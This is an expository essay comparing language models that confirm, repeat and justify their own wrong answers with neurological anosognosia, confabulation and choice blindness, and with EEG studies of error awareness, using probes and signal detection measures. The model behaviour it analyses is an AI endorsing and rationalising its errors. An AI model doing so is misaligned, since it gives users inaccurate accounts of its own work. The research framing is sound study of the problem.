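# Why language models defend their errors instead of detecting them

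## What counts as detecting an error and what counts as defending it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often confirm their wrong answers when a user asks, repeat them, or give reasons for them. The same model may reject some of those mistakes when they appear to come from another speaker. Researchers have also found that the numbers a model computes internally often differ between right and wrong answers, even when the text shows no doubt. Among people, some patients with brain damage similarly deny a paralysis that everyone around them can see, and healthy volunteers miss some of their own slips in laboratory tasks. *Editorial for E-Book* (Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger, 2013), which introduces a collection of research on such slips, separates errors that people become aware of from errors they don't recognise, and adds that nobody fully understands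 what makes the difference.

Comparing people with models needs careful wording because "it noticed the error" can mean several things. In an invented exchange, a user asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1867 instead of 1869. The user asks it to check the date. The model replies that 1867 is correct, since work began in 1859 and took eight years. The starting year is right, but the work took ten years, and the figure of eight fits only the wrong answer.

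### Five steps that can fail separately

A full correction of the canal date would have gone like this:

1. The model knows the right answer, in the sense that 1869 is somewhere recoverable from it.
2. Its internal activity registers that 1867 is wrong.
3. It reports this, by writing "no" or "that date is wrong".
4. It changes the answer.
5. The new answer is the right one, 1869 and not, say, 1871.

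A failure at any of these steps can leave the user with a wrong date, and success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, a model can know a fact and still fail to give it as an answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a fact as fully known if the model ranks the right answer above every wrong candidate. It describes questions on which a model passes that test but never writes the right answer in 1,000 attempts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) instead checks knowledge with plain questions. One model gave both facts needed to choose between two scientists but still chose the wrong one about 19% of the time.

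Detecting an error does not require knowing the right answer. Someone may be sure that 1867 is wrong and have no idea what should replace it. An experimenter can test correction separately from detection by telling the model that it was wrong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini then corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions, and about 20% when hints also pointed to the suspect words. Reporting an error also does not guarantee that a model will fix it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained small models to announce their mistakes and found that the models often did so and then repeated the same mistake.

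A step in the list does not always need the one before it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models whether their wrong solutions to school mathematics problems were right, and separately asked them to check and redo the work. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its wrong solutions and corrected 29%, while GPT-3.5 flagged 82% and corrected 27%. A model that solves the problem again can reach the right answer without identifying the old one as wrong. Whether people must be aware of an error to adjust after it is a similar question, which Klein and colleagues list as open.

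In a long answer, a model must also find where the error is. A proof, unlike a date, may have forty places where it could go wrong. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) treats finding the error as the harder part, because in earlier work models could repair errors that someone had pointed out but could not reliably find them on their own.

### Three forms of defence

A wrong answer is a defended error if the model endorses, keeps or justifies it. The model endorses the answer if it says yes when someone asks whether the answer is right. It keeps the answer if it gives 1867 again when free to give another year. It justifies the answer if it gives reasons for it, such as the eight years of digging.

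Endorsing, keeping and justifying a wrong answer tend to occur together in conversation, but they can also occur separately, and experiments measure them in different ways. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measures the first two separately. The model answers a question, sees its answer and judges it with a Y or an N, then answers the question again. The researchers can count how often it endorses a wrong answer, how often it changes one, and how often the change is an improvement. A model might write that its date for a canal's opening "could be off" and then give 1867 again, which is keeping the answer without endorsing it. It might also explain why the canal opened in 1867 when a user asks for an explanation, but reject the same date in a yes-or-no question. Justification is the hardest of the three to score because somebody has to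 read the reasons and decide whether they support the error or just appear alongside it.

Here, "defend" describes a model's text and implies no motive, although in everyday speech the word suggests pride or fear of looking foolish. A model that only vaguely associates the canal with the 1860s may well say yes to 1867, and in that case it had no better judgment to suppress. Calling the reply a lie would require evidence that the model represented the date as false and that this representation shaped what it wrote. The clinical term "confabulation" is closer, meaning a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive and without being aware that it is false. But a model's behaviour cannot establish even that it is unaware, so the plain term for what it produces at the third step is an "error report", meaning text stating that an error has occurred.

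### Tokens, turns and prefill

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, often the most probable, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. So once "1867" is on the page it is input, just as the user's question is. The model cannot go back and erase it and can only write something after it. (Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can at least do some of their revising before the user sees a date.)

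A chat is also one continuous text. Special markers divide it into user turns and model turns, and apart from differences of style, only these markers indicate who wrote which part. A researcher can therefore run an experiment by typing "1867" into the model's turn and letting the model continue from there. Text inserted this way is called a prefill, and nothing in the input identifies it as someone else's work.

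An error is on-policy if the model itself produced it, and off-policy if someone else wrote it and placed it in the model's text. ("Policy" is the machine-learning term for a system's way of choosing its outputs.) With off-policy errors, researchers can put the same mistake in the model's turn and in the user's turn, so a difference in the response cannot come from the mistake. But an invented mistake may be one the model would never have made, which could make it easier to spot. In the most extreme case that Wu and colleagues report, a model recognised 94% of inserted errors in small Sudoku puzzles, but only 8% of the errors made by a twin model trained without insertions.

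The label "on-policy" can be misleading. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) has a condition in which a model begins its own solution, the researchers alter the beginning, and the model continues. The paper calls this a perturbed on-policy stub. Because the researchers introduced the error into the model's own reasoning, it should be grouped with off-policy errors when asking whether models catch their own mistakes.

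### Activations and probes

A typical model has several dozen layers between input and output. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, each layer computes an internal state for every position in the text, a state can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, and the answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position. Each state is a list of numbers called activations, a few thousand of them in a small model. In the canal example, the states at "1867" cannot reflect the user's later request to check the date, whereas the states at any position after the date can draw on the whole answer.

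An error signal, in a brain or a model, is activity that differs between right and wrong responses without any outside feedback. To look for one in a model, researchers usually train a probe. They collect activations from many answers whose correctness they already know, taking one layer and one position at a time, and fit a small classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, use the standard form,

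$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{s_i} + b\right)$$

where $a_i$ is one activation, $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are its average and spread in the training data, the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from the fitting, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. They repeat this at every layer and score each probe on examples it has not seen. The simplicity is deliberate. A weighted sum can succeed only if the two kinds of case already lie apart along some direction in the activations, while a more flexible classifier might work out the distinction for itself.

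As Laubrock stresses, a successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, but leaves open whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. A probe may also be picking up on surface features, such as an answer being short or broken off, rather than an internal signal of whether the answer is correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write out logical conclusions and found that ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better.

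The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, so it can be computed without choosing a cutoff above which an answer is called wrong.

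### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

A model that says "yes" or "no" does have a cut-off, and its position can hide how much the model can tell apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people detecting faint signals, deals with this. Let H be the share of right answers that a model endorses and F the share of wrong answers that it endorses. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

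where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The picture behind the formulas is that every answer evokes some amount of evidence that it is right. Evidence for right answers and evidence for wrong ones form two bell curves of equal width, and the model says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is d', the sensitivity. The distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them is c, the criterion. If the midpoint is zero, then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c; subtracting one from the other gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

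A model that endorses 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones has a d' of about 0.76 and a c of about −0.90, since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52. It discriminates weakly between right and wrong answers and has a strong bias towards "yes". The next table compares it with two other hypothetical models that also endorse 70% of their errors. The last two columns give the shares of right and wrong answers that each model would endorse if its threshold were at the midpoint.

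| Right answers endorsed (H) | Wrong answers endorsed (F) | d' | c | H at midpoint | F at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 65% | 35% |
| 99% | 70% | 1.80 | −1.43 | 82% | 18% |

A user who saw only the wrong answers would find that the three models defend them equally often. But changing the threshold makes the last model a decent checker, while the first only rejects more answers, right and wrong alike. The flagging rates that Li reports are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they cover only wrong solutions. GPT-3.5's 82% could mean that it detects errors well or that it tends to flag any solution, and we can't tell which without its verdicts on right solutions.

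When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers such as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, first move the rates slightly away from those extremes. Papers also use "conservative" in opposite senses. Kumaran and colleagues use it for a strong lean towards "yes", while Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it for reluctance to say yes, so the sign of c and the definition of a "hit" are safer guides than the word. For judgments about one's own answers, d' is only approximate because the two curves are neither bell-shaped nor equally wide, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. They recommend measures built on graded confidence. The AUROC is one of these, but it also tends to rise when the questions get easier, so it is awkward for comparing models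 of different ability.

A bias towards answering "yes" and an inability to tell right from wrong are different faults that need different remedies. In an extreme case of bias reported by Villuri and colleagues, a small model said "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions it was shown, half of them invalid. Those answers alone would have given a sensitivity (d') of zero. Yet the model's internal preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger for the valid conclusions, and moving one cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. If that preference had carried no information but a probe had still found some, the remedy would have had to work on the model's internals. If the probe had found nothing either, recalibration could not have helped, and the model would have needed better training, more computation or an outside check. Dong and colleagues found a similar split in models judging whether an action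 was worth taking. Adding a fixed direction to the activations moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, whereas training on correct labels raised sensitivity. Instructions seem to work mostly on the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth found this for refusals of unsafe requests across 13 models, and "check your work carefully" may well often do the same, making models admit to more errors without making them better at identifying which answers are wrong.

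Whether a lean towards "yes" is a fault depends on what the checking is for. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right. The middle model in the table then gives a correct verdict on 78% of them. With its threshold at the midpoint, it would manage only 65%, because it would reject so many good answers. If it endorsed everything, it would reach 80% but catch no errors. When sensitivity is this low, a developer who rewards correct verdicts on such a mix in effect rewards the lean. But a user who wants to know whether the canal date is safe to print would accept many false alarms to catch the wrong date, 1867.

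## Clinical cases of people who do not notice their errors or explain them away

A doctor asks a patient with a paralysed left arm to raise it, and the patient says the arm has just gone up. The patient has endorsed a false answer about their own performance, much as a model does when it confirms that the canal opened in 1867. Neurologists can also observe whether such a patient behaves like someone who is paralysed, and whether the belief lasts over the next few weeks.

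### Unawareness of paralysis, blindness and faulty speech

The French neurologist Babinski (1914), in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (paralysis of one side of the body), named the condition anosognosia, from Greek words meaning "without knowledge of disease". Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, recount that he excluded patients with marked mental decline, so general confusion could not explain the denials, and concluded that the patients were not pretending. One of them told him, "It is not as if I am paralyzed."

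Patients paralysed on one side may say that they can walk or climb stairs, and some claim to have made a movement that never happened, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025). *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a man who, when the doctor asked if he could move his left hand, took hold of it with his right and shook it vigorously. Other patients blame a sprain or a recent cold, and their explanations can grow more elaborate as the doctor presses. Something similar happens in spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left. *Visuospatial Neglect* mentions patients who miss all the targets on the left of a page and then say they were tired or the task was boring.

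Estimates of how often anosognosia follows right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54%, depending on the method. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 people with right-hemisphere strokes and weak or paralysed left arms. They first asked each patient a general question about their complaints, then asked about the arm, and finally asked the patient to move it.

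| Time after stroke | Patients examined | Reported the weakness after a general question | Reported it after a question about the arm | Admitted it only after trying to move | Never admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50 | 50% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| 1 week | 44 | 57% | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| 6 months | 19 | 89% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

The last two columns count as anosognosia, so the rate was 32% at three days, 18% at one week and 5% (one patient) at six months. Five of the 19 patients seen at six months had regained almost normal strength and had little weakness to deny, but excluding them still leaves only one in 14 with anosognosia. A bigger problem is that most of the original group did not return, and the missing patients may have been more likely to be unaware of their weakness.

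The same patients rated how well they could do things like comb their hair or open a bottle. At three days, 69% overrated what they could do with the left hand or with both hands, and 54% still did so just after trying. Nobody overrated what they could do with the right hand. Their estimates of how many words they could list in a minute were fairly normal and unrelated to the anosognosia. A general loss of self-criticism would not produce this pattern, so the failure seems to have been specific to the paralysed side.

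People can also deny that they are blind. Langer and Bogousslavsky retell a letter by the Roman philosopher Seneca about a woman who suddenly lost her sight and kept asking her keeper to take her out, saying the house was dark. The condition is now named after Gabriel Anton, who described it in 1899. LITFL's *Joseph Babinski*, a medical reference page, traces most cases to damage to both occipital lobes, where the brain processes vision. Someone who receives no visual information and does not know they are blind could reasonably conclude that the house is dark.

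In Wernicke's aphasia, speech stays fluent but fills with wrong or invented words, and the speaker often carries on as if it made sense. Poor comprehension is an obvious explanation, since someone who cannot follow speech cannot check it, but it may not be the whole explanation. Shuren and colleagues (1995) described a patient who picked out speech errors better from a recording than while speaking, which suggests that the patient had difficulty talking and checking at the same time.

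### Signs that some patients register the deficit

Some patients who deny a paralysis avoid tasks that need the paralysed arm, or stay in bed. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment in which Nardone and colleagues had patients with anosognosia respond to a target while a distracting word appeared. The patients were slower than healthy people when the word related to paralysis, but not when it was neutral. So the topic of paralysis affected them in a way their answers did not show. But a word can catch a person's attention even if that person does not believe, at any level, that they are paralysed.

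Patients' answers about their disability can also depend on the point of view in the question. Instead of asking how well the patient can tie a knot, an examiner may ask, "If I were in your present state, how well would I be able to?" Langer and Bogousslavsky cite studies that found this effect, and an early report of patients who recognised their disability only when asked in the third person. This is probably the nearest clinical parallel to a model that rejects a mistake in a user's message after endorsing the same mistake in its own.

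Cold water in the ear has a more dramatic effect. Holé and colleagues ran 60 cc of water at 20°C into patients' left ears for 30 seconds to stimulate the balance organs. Of the three patients with anosognosia, two denied their paralysis completely, and the third conceded some trouble only under insistent questioning, adding, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". After the water, all three were fully aware of their deficits. The effect lasts about 15 minutes. The study would be weak evidence alone, because it had only three such patients, no placebo and examiners who knew about the treatment, but earlier studies had reported the same remission.

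Another task in the study makes it unlikely that the water just made the patients more alert. Eight patients with neglect, including these three, named the towns they could picture on a map of France. The median number of towns named on the left, or western, side rose from 0.5 before the water to 7 after it, while the total hardly changed. The patients must have had the western towns in memory all along. It is less clear whether they had also known about the paralysis all along. The water may have uncovered that knowledge, or it may have restored signals that let them work it out then.

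Patients can also admit a paralysis without believing in it. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a woman who suggested that her doctor step aside in case her paralysed leg kicked him. After repeated demonstrations of the paralysis, she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When the doctor asked very soon afterwards if she believed it, she said no. She apparently admitted her error because the doctor insisted, not because she had detected it herself.

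### False memories in Korsakoff's syndrome

Confabulation is best known from disorders of memory. Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers, leaves people barely able to form new memories. If someone asks a man who has been in hospital for months what he did yesterday, he may describe a day at the office and believe he is remembering it.

Michael Kopelman, a British neuropsychiatrist, drew the standard distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation in 1987, after studying patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Provoked confabulations are brief wrong answers to direct questions, while spontaneous ones come without prompting and tend to be elaborate and confident. Kopelman found that healthy people who recalled a story after a long delay made errors much like the patients' provoked ones. He therefore took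 provoked confabulation to be a normal response to a weak memory, and suspected that the spontaneous kind requires frontal lobe damage as well. If so, a false answer to a direct question is poor evidence that a patient cannot monitor their own errors, since anyone with a faint memory might give one.

Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, describes a woman who insisted on leaving hospital to feed her baby, who was by then over thirty. He argues that such patients, known as spontaneous confabulators, fail to filter out memories that are irrelevant to the present. In his test, people watch a series of pictures and point out any that repeat. They then see the same pictures in a new series and must ignore the first series, reporting only repeats within the new one. Spontaneous confabulators do about as well on the first run as other patients with memory loss, but in later runs they increasingly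 report as repeats pictures that they had previously seen only in an earlier run. The pictures really are familiar, but the patients seem to lack a sense that the familiarity comes from another occasion.

The strategic-retrieval account of Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and others attributes confabulation to a failure in checking memories in general. A question brings a candidate memory to mind, a quick feeling of rightness lets it through or stops it, and slower checks compare it with whatever else the person knows. *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* similarly links human confabulation to deficits in monitoring and verification during retrieval. Gilboa and colleagues (2006) tested the two accounts against each other by asking patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Confabulating patients introduced odd, idiosyncratic errors into these too. Such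 errors are hard to explain on Schnider's account, because a fairy tale is not a memory from the wrong period of someone's life.

### Reasons for choices a person did not make

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In these "split-brain" patients, each half receives visual input only from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can produce speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the side visible to his left hemisphere and a snow scene on the side visible to his right. Asked to ​choose matching pictures, P.S. pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to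 clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not received the image of the snow scene, so he explained the shovel using only the claw and the choices he could see his hands make. The striking examples come from a handful of people with long-standing epilepsy, so they don't establish how often people invent reasons in this way.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a similar effect, which they called choice blindness, in healthy people. They showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. The volunteers noticed about 13% of these swaps at once, and about a quarter when counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the rest,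 they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. These reasons were about as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices.

Some volunteers may have noticed and been too polite to complain, although the interviews afterwards gave them a chance to say so. The choice also mattered little to them, and they would presumably be more likely to notice a swap if it mattered more. Even so, healthy people can sincerely defend an answer that isn't theirs. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws on a similar finding by Nisbett and Wilson, who reported in 1977 that people gave plausible reasons for their preferences which did not match what had influenced them. The 2026 paper suggests that language models may likewise generate explanations without access to the causes they describe.

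### Whether unawareness needs two faults

Losing feeling in an arm might explain why a patient does not notice that it no longer moves, but not why the patient still believes it moves after watching it lie still. The two-factor theory, which Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and others developed for delusions, attributes these failures to separate faults. One produces the false idea, and the other stops the person from rejecting it when it is implausible or the evidence contradicts it.

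The theory's standard example is Capgras syndrome, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced their spouse. According to the theory, the patient has lost the usual emotional response to a familiar face, so the spouse looks right but feels like a stranger. Some people with frontal-lobe damage have also lost that response but do not believe in impostors, so something else must have gone wrong in Capgras patients.

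The stroke data fit this reasoning in part. Eight of Vocat and colleagues' patients had the worst possible score for sensing the position of the arm but reported their weakness at the first general question, so losing that sense is not enough to cause unawareness. At three days, 14 of the 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe loss of position sense were at least partly unaware, as were 8 of the 16 with one of these and 2 of the 14 with neither. But neglect may only make the paralysis harder to discover, in which case it belongs to the first fault. In a word-guessing study that Langer and Bogousslavsky cite, patients with anosognosia held on to wrong guesses even when new clues contradicted them. This counts as defending an error, so it bears more directly on the second fault.

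Critics complain that the second factor mostly names the puzzle without explaining it. Langer and Bogousslavsky ask what process makes it hard to reject a hypothesis, and the theory has no agreed answer. A general loss of mental flexibility is the obvious candidate, but Vocat and colleagues found no relation between anosognosia and their tests of flexibility. They also found one unaware patient with intact position sense and another with no sign of neglect. They favour an explanation based on a mixture of deficits that varies from patient to patient over one based on any fixed pair.

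A single fault might even be enough to cause anosognosia. Kenneth Heilman, an American neurologist, proposed that the brain normally compares the movement it intended with the movement that occurred. If the patient never forms the intention, the brain expects no movement and finds no mismatch. Recordings from one patient with anosognosia supported this idea, showing no contraction in chest muscles that should have tensed during an attempt to move the arm. Another patient's muscles did contract, but only when the patient imagined a two-handed action. Because these two cases conflict, Heilman's proposal may hold for only some patients.

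The oldest rival explanation is that patients deny a disability because they cannot bear it. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued this from the 1950s, adding that people who were perfectionist before their illness are especially prone to denial. Supporters point to the signs of hidden knowledge, the effect of third-person questions and improvements after psychotherapy. But there are strong objections. Damage to nerves outside the brain can paralyse a limb just as completely, yet it almost never leads to anosognosia. Patients also deny one disability while admitting another. Cold water in the ear can relieve anosognosia, although it should not remove a motive for denial. Vocat and colleagues also found no link between anosognosia and optimism.

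Anosognosia also appears far more often after damage to the right hemisphere than to the left, which is hard to explain by psychology alone. This evidence is limited, though, because the usual interviews rely on language, which left-hemisphere strokes often impair. Beccherle and colleagues cite a test with drawings that found signs of anosognosia in 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage. Motives may well affect which explanation patients give or how strongly they hold to it, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the unawareness. Inferring a motive from a model's denial would be at least as rash as inferring one from a patient's.

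If a distinct checking system exists, damage to it should show up in brain scans. Researchers have focused largely on the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain that processes signals from the body. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) proposes that its front part contributes to noticing one's mistakes and its rear part to noticing paralysis. In healthy people, the front part is more active during errors they notice than during errors they miss. But Vocat and colleagues linked anosognosia three days after a stroke to damage in the front part especially, which does not fit that division neatly. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that no study had directly connected the symptoms of anosognosia with the brain's responses to errors. A larger study, *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues,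 2019), examined 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and traced the condition to disconnections in three separate networks, so the insula is at most part of the explanation.

### Confabulation scores for a reasoning model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns Kopelman's distinction into three measurements on a language model. One is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

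$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, and the paper treats low entropy as confident delivery. The second is an elaboration ratio, which stands in for how much narrative surrounds the answer. The third is the gap between the confidence the model states and its actual confidence, as a sign of failed self-monitoring.

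The researchers applied these measures to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its answers were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). The automatic labels agreed fairly well with 50 labels that people assigned by hand (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

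Reasoning turned a model that mostly refused to answer into one that mostly made things up. A greater readiness to answer could account for much of that change, even if the model got no better or worse at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The result also comes from a single model that is tiny by current standards. "Spontaneous" also has a different meaning here, because every answer was a reply to a direct question, whereas Kopelman used the word for people who confabulated without being asked anything.

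*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines "confabulation" differently, as a wrong output that persists when the prompt, random seed and sampling settings change. These errors often persist because the training data lacked the fact. The paper uses "semantic illusion" for mistakes a model makes despite having the relevant information. Rates of confabulation from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

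Calling a model anosognosic would imply that it has lost the ability to detect its errors. Before their strokes, Vocat's patients could presumably tell whether their left arm had moved, and most of those examined months later could tell again. Nobody has shown that a model that defends a wrong date ever had a comparable ability. A model also has no body and no lesion, so findings about the insula do not tell researchers where to look inside it. The choice-blindness volunteers are a closer match, because they had no brain damage and gave reasons for whatever was put in front of them. But they were defending a choice they had not made, so the photograph trick corresponds more closely to asking a model to explain a prefilled date than to asking it to explain a date it wrote itself, such as 1867.

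## Laboratory studies of the brain's error signals

Healthy people defend some choices they never made, but they also catch many of their own mistakes within a fraction of a second. Rabbitt (1966) timed volunteers in tasks with four or ten possible responses. Their errors and corrections both came 100 to 150 milliseconds (ms) faster than equivalent correct responses. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual, an effect now known as post-error slowing.

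In later experiments Rabbitt gave people no indication that they had made an error, and they could still correct themselves accurately by making the response they should have made. They were faster and more accurate at this than at making one common response to every error. They seem to have had the right response ready almost as soon as they made the wrong one, probably because they had acted before they finished processing the stimulus. If they had first detected the error and then worked out the correction, the common response should have been quicker, because it requires only knowing that something went wrong.

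### The error-related negativity and the error positivity

From around 1990, researchers looked for traces of this process in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp. The voltage after any single error mostly reflects unrelated activity, so researchers take the segment of recording around each response, align the segments at the moment of response, and average errors and correct responses separately. Averaging 25 trials shrinks the unrelated activity about fivefold. Subtracting the correct-response average from the error average leaves a difference of a few microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt).

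Many of these studies use the flanker task, in which people must quickly identify a middle letter, such as the H in SHS, and ignore its neighbours. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a 2012 review, reports that error rates on such strings can exceed 20% under modest time pressure. Two changes in scalp voltage follow the errors. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip over the front and middle of the scalp that peaks 50 to 100 ms after the response. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower rise farther back, about 200 to 500 ms after the response.

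The ERN begins too early to depend much on seeing or feeling the finger move, so it must draw largely on information already inside the brain. Most studies trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Manoach and Agam (2013), in *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders*, describe a study that combined EEG with magnetic recordings and placed the source farther back, in the posterior cingulate. The source of the Pe is even less certain.

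### Errors that people correct without noticing

People usually know when they have pressed the wrong button, so researchers needed a task with many unnoticed errors to find out whether the two potentials depend on awareness. *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2001) used eye movements. A circle flashed on one side of a screen, and 15 students had to look at the opposite side. A flash attracts the eyes automatically, so the students often looked towards it before looking away. About a second after each flash, they pressed the space bar if they thought they had looked the wrong way.

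| Type of trial | Share of trials | Reaction time | Time from error to correction | Reaction time on the next correct trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 323 ms | – | – |
| Noticed error | 7.4% | 194 ms | 314 ms | 349 ms |
| Unnoticed error | 11.2% | 200 ms | 200 ms | 321 ms |

In the remaining 1.5% of trials, students reported an error after a correct movement. Students failed to report most of their errors, but their eyes then moved to the right place after about 97% of all errors, and got there sooner when the error went unnoticed. Only noticed errors slowed the next response.

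The ERN was about as large after unnoticed errors as after noticed ones. The Pe was much smaller after unnoticed errors, though probably not absent. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggest that the remaining Pe came from errors that students had half noticed and decided not to report. They also concede that a student might have been briefly aware of an error but lost track of it before being able to report it. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a person can correct an error and have a normal early brain response to it without being able to report it a second later.

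Later results complicate the finding about the ERN. In *Error Awareness Revisited* (2011), Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger ran two versions of the eye-movement task with 17 people each, and in both they found a larger ERN after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. The second version copied the timing of the 2001 experiment to rule out timing as the explanation. The average deflection in the second version was −1.2 µV after noticed errors and −0.5 µV after unnoticed ones but, unexpectedly, −1.25 µV after correct movements. The ERN therefore did not distinguish noticed errors from correct movements in that comparison, although it was slightly larger after noticed errors once the researchers had equalised the numbers of trials.

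Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, list seven studies that found no link between the ERN and awareness and four that found one. They suspect that the way people report errors explains part of the disagreement. The students in 2001 pressed a key only if they noticed an error, which may discourage reports when someone is unsure or pressed for time. Half-noticed errors are then counted as unnoticed, which makes noticed and unnoticed errors look more alike. Wessel and colleagues instead made people choose between "correct" and "wrong" after every trial. But the Pe differed clearly between noticed and unnoticed errors in the 2001 data despite the same problem, so any link between awareness and the ERN is probably weaker than the link with the Pe.

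Whether noticed and unnoticed errors produce different brain signals can also depend on how researchers analyse the recording. *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors, but the rhythm at 4 to 8 cycles per second was stronger after noticed ones.

In an earlier flanker experiment, Scheffers and Coles (2000) made the letters hard to read and asked people how sure they were that each response was right. Occasionally someone pressed the correct key but was certain it was wrong, presumably after misreading the letter. These correct responses produced a large ERN, while errors that people were sure were correct produced only a small one. The ERN thus depended on which response the person believed was right. Psychologists distinguish slips, in which someone knows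 what to do but does something else, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Someone who types that the Suez Canal opened in 1867 because they believe it is making a mistake, so there is no reason to expect an ERN.

### Response conflict or a worse outcome than expected

Early accounts held that the brain compares the response it made with the response it should have made, and that the ERN reflects the mismatch. Two later theories explain how this signal could arise without a dedicated comparison.

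Nick Yeung, Jonathan Cohen and Matthew Botvinick proposed in 2004 that the ERN reflects conflict between responses. As Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) describe the idea in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, evidence for each possible response builds up until one reaches a threshold and the person acts. After a hasty error, the brain keeps processing the stimulus, so evidence for the correct response catches up while the wrong response is still active. Such models usually measure conflict by multiplying the activations of the two responses. If the wrong response has an activation of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, the product is 0.09, but if both are at 0.6, it is 0.36. The continued processing would also explain Rabbitt's fast corrections. On this account, the brain can produce an error signal as a by-product of shifting towards the correct response, before any part of it has judged the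 first response to be wrong.

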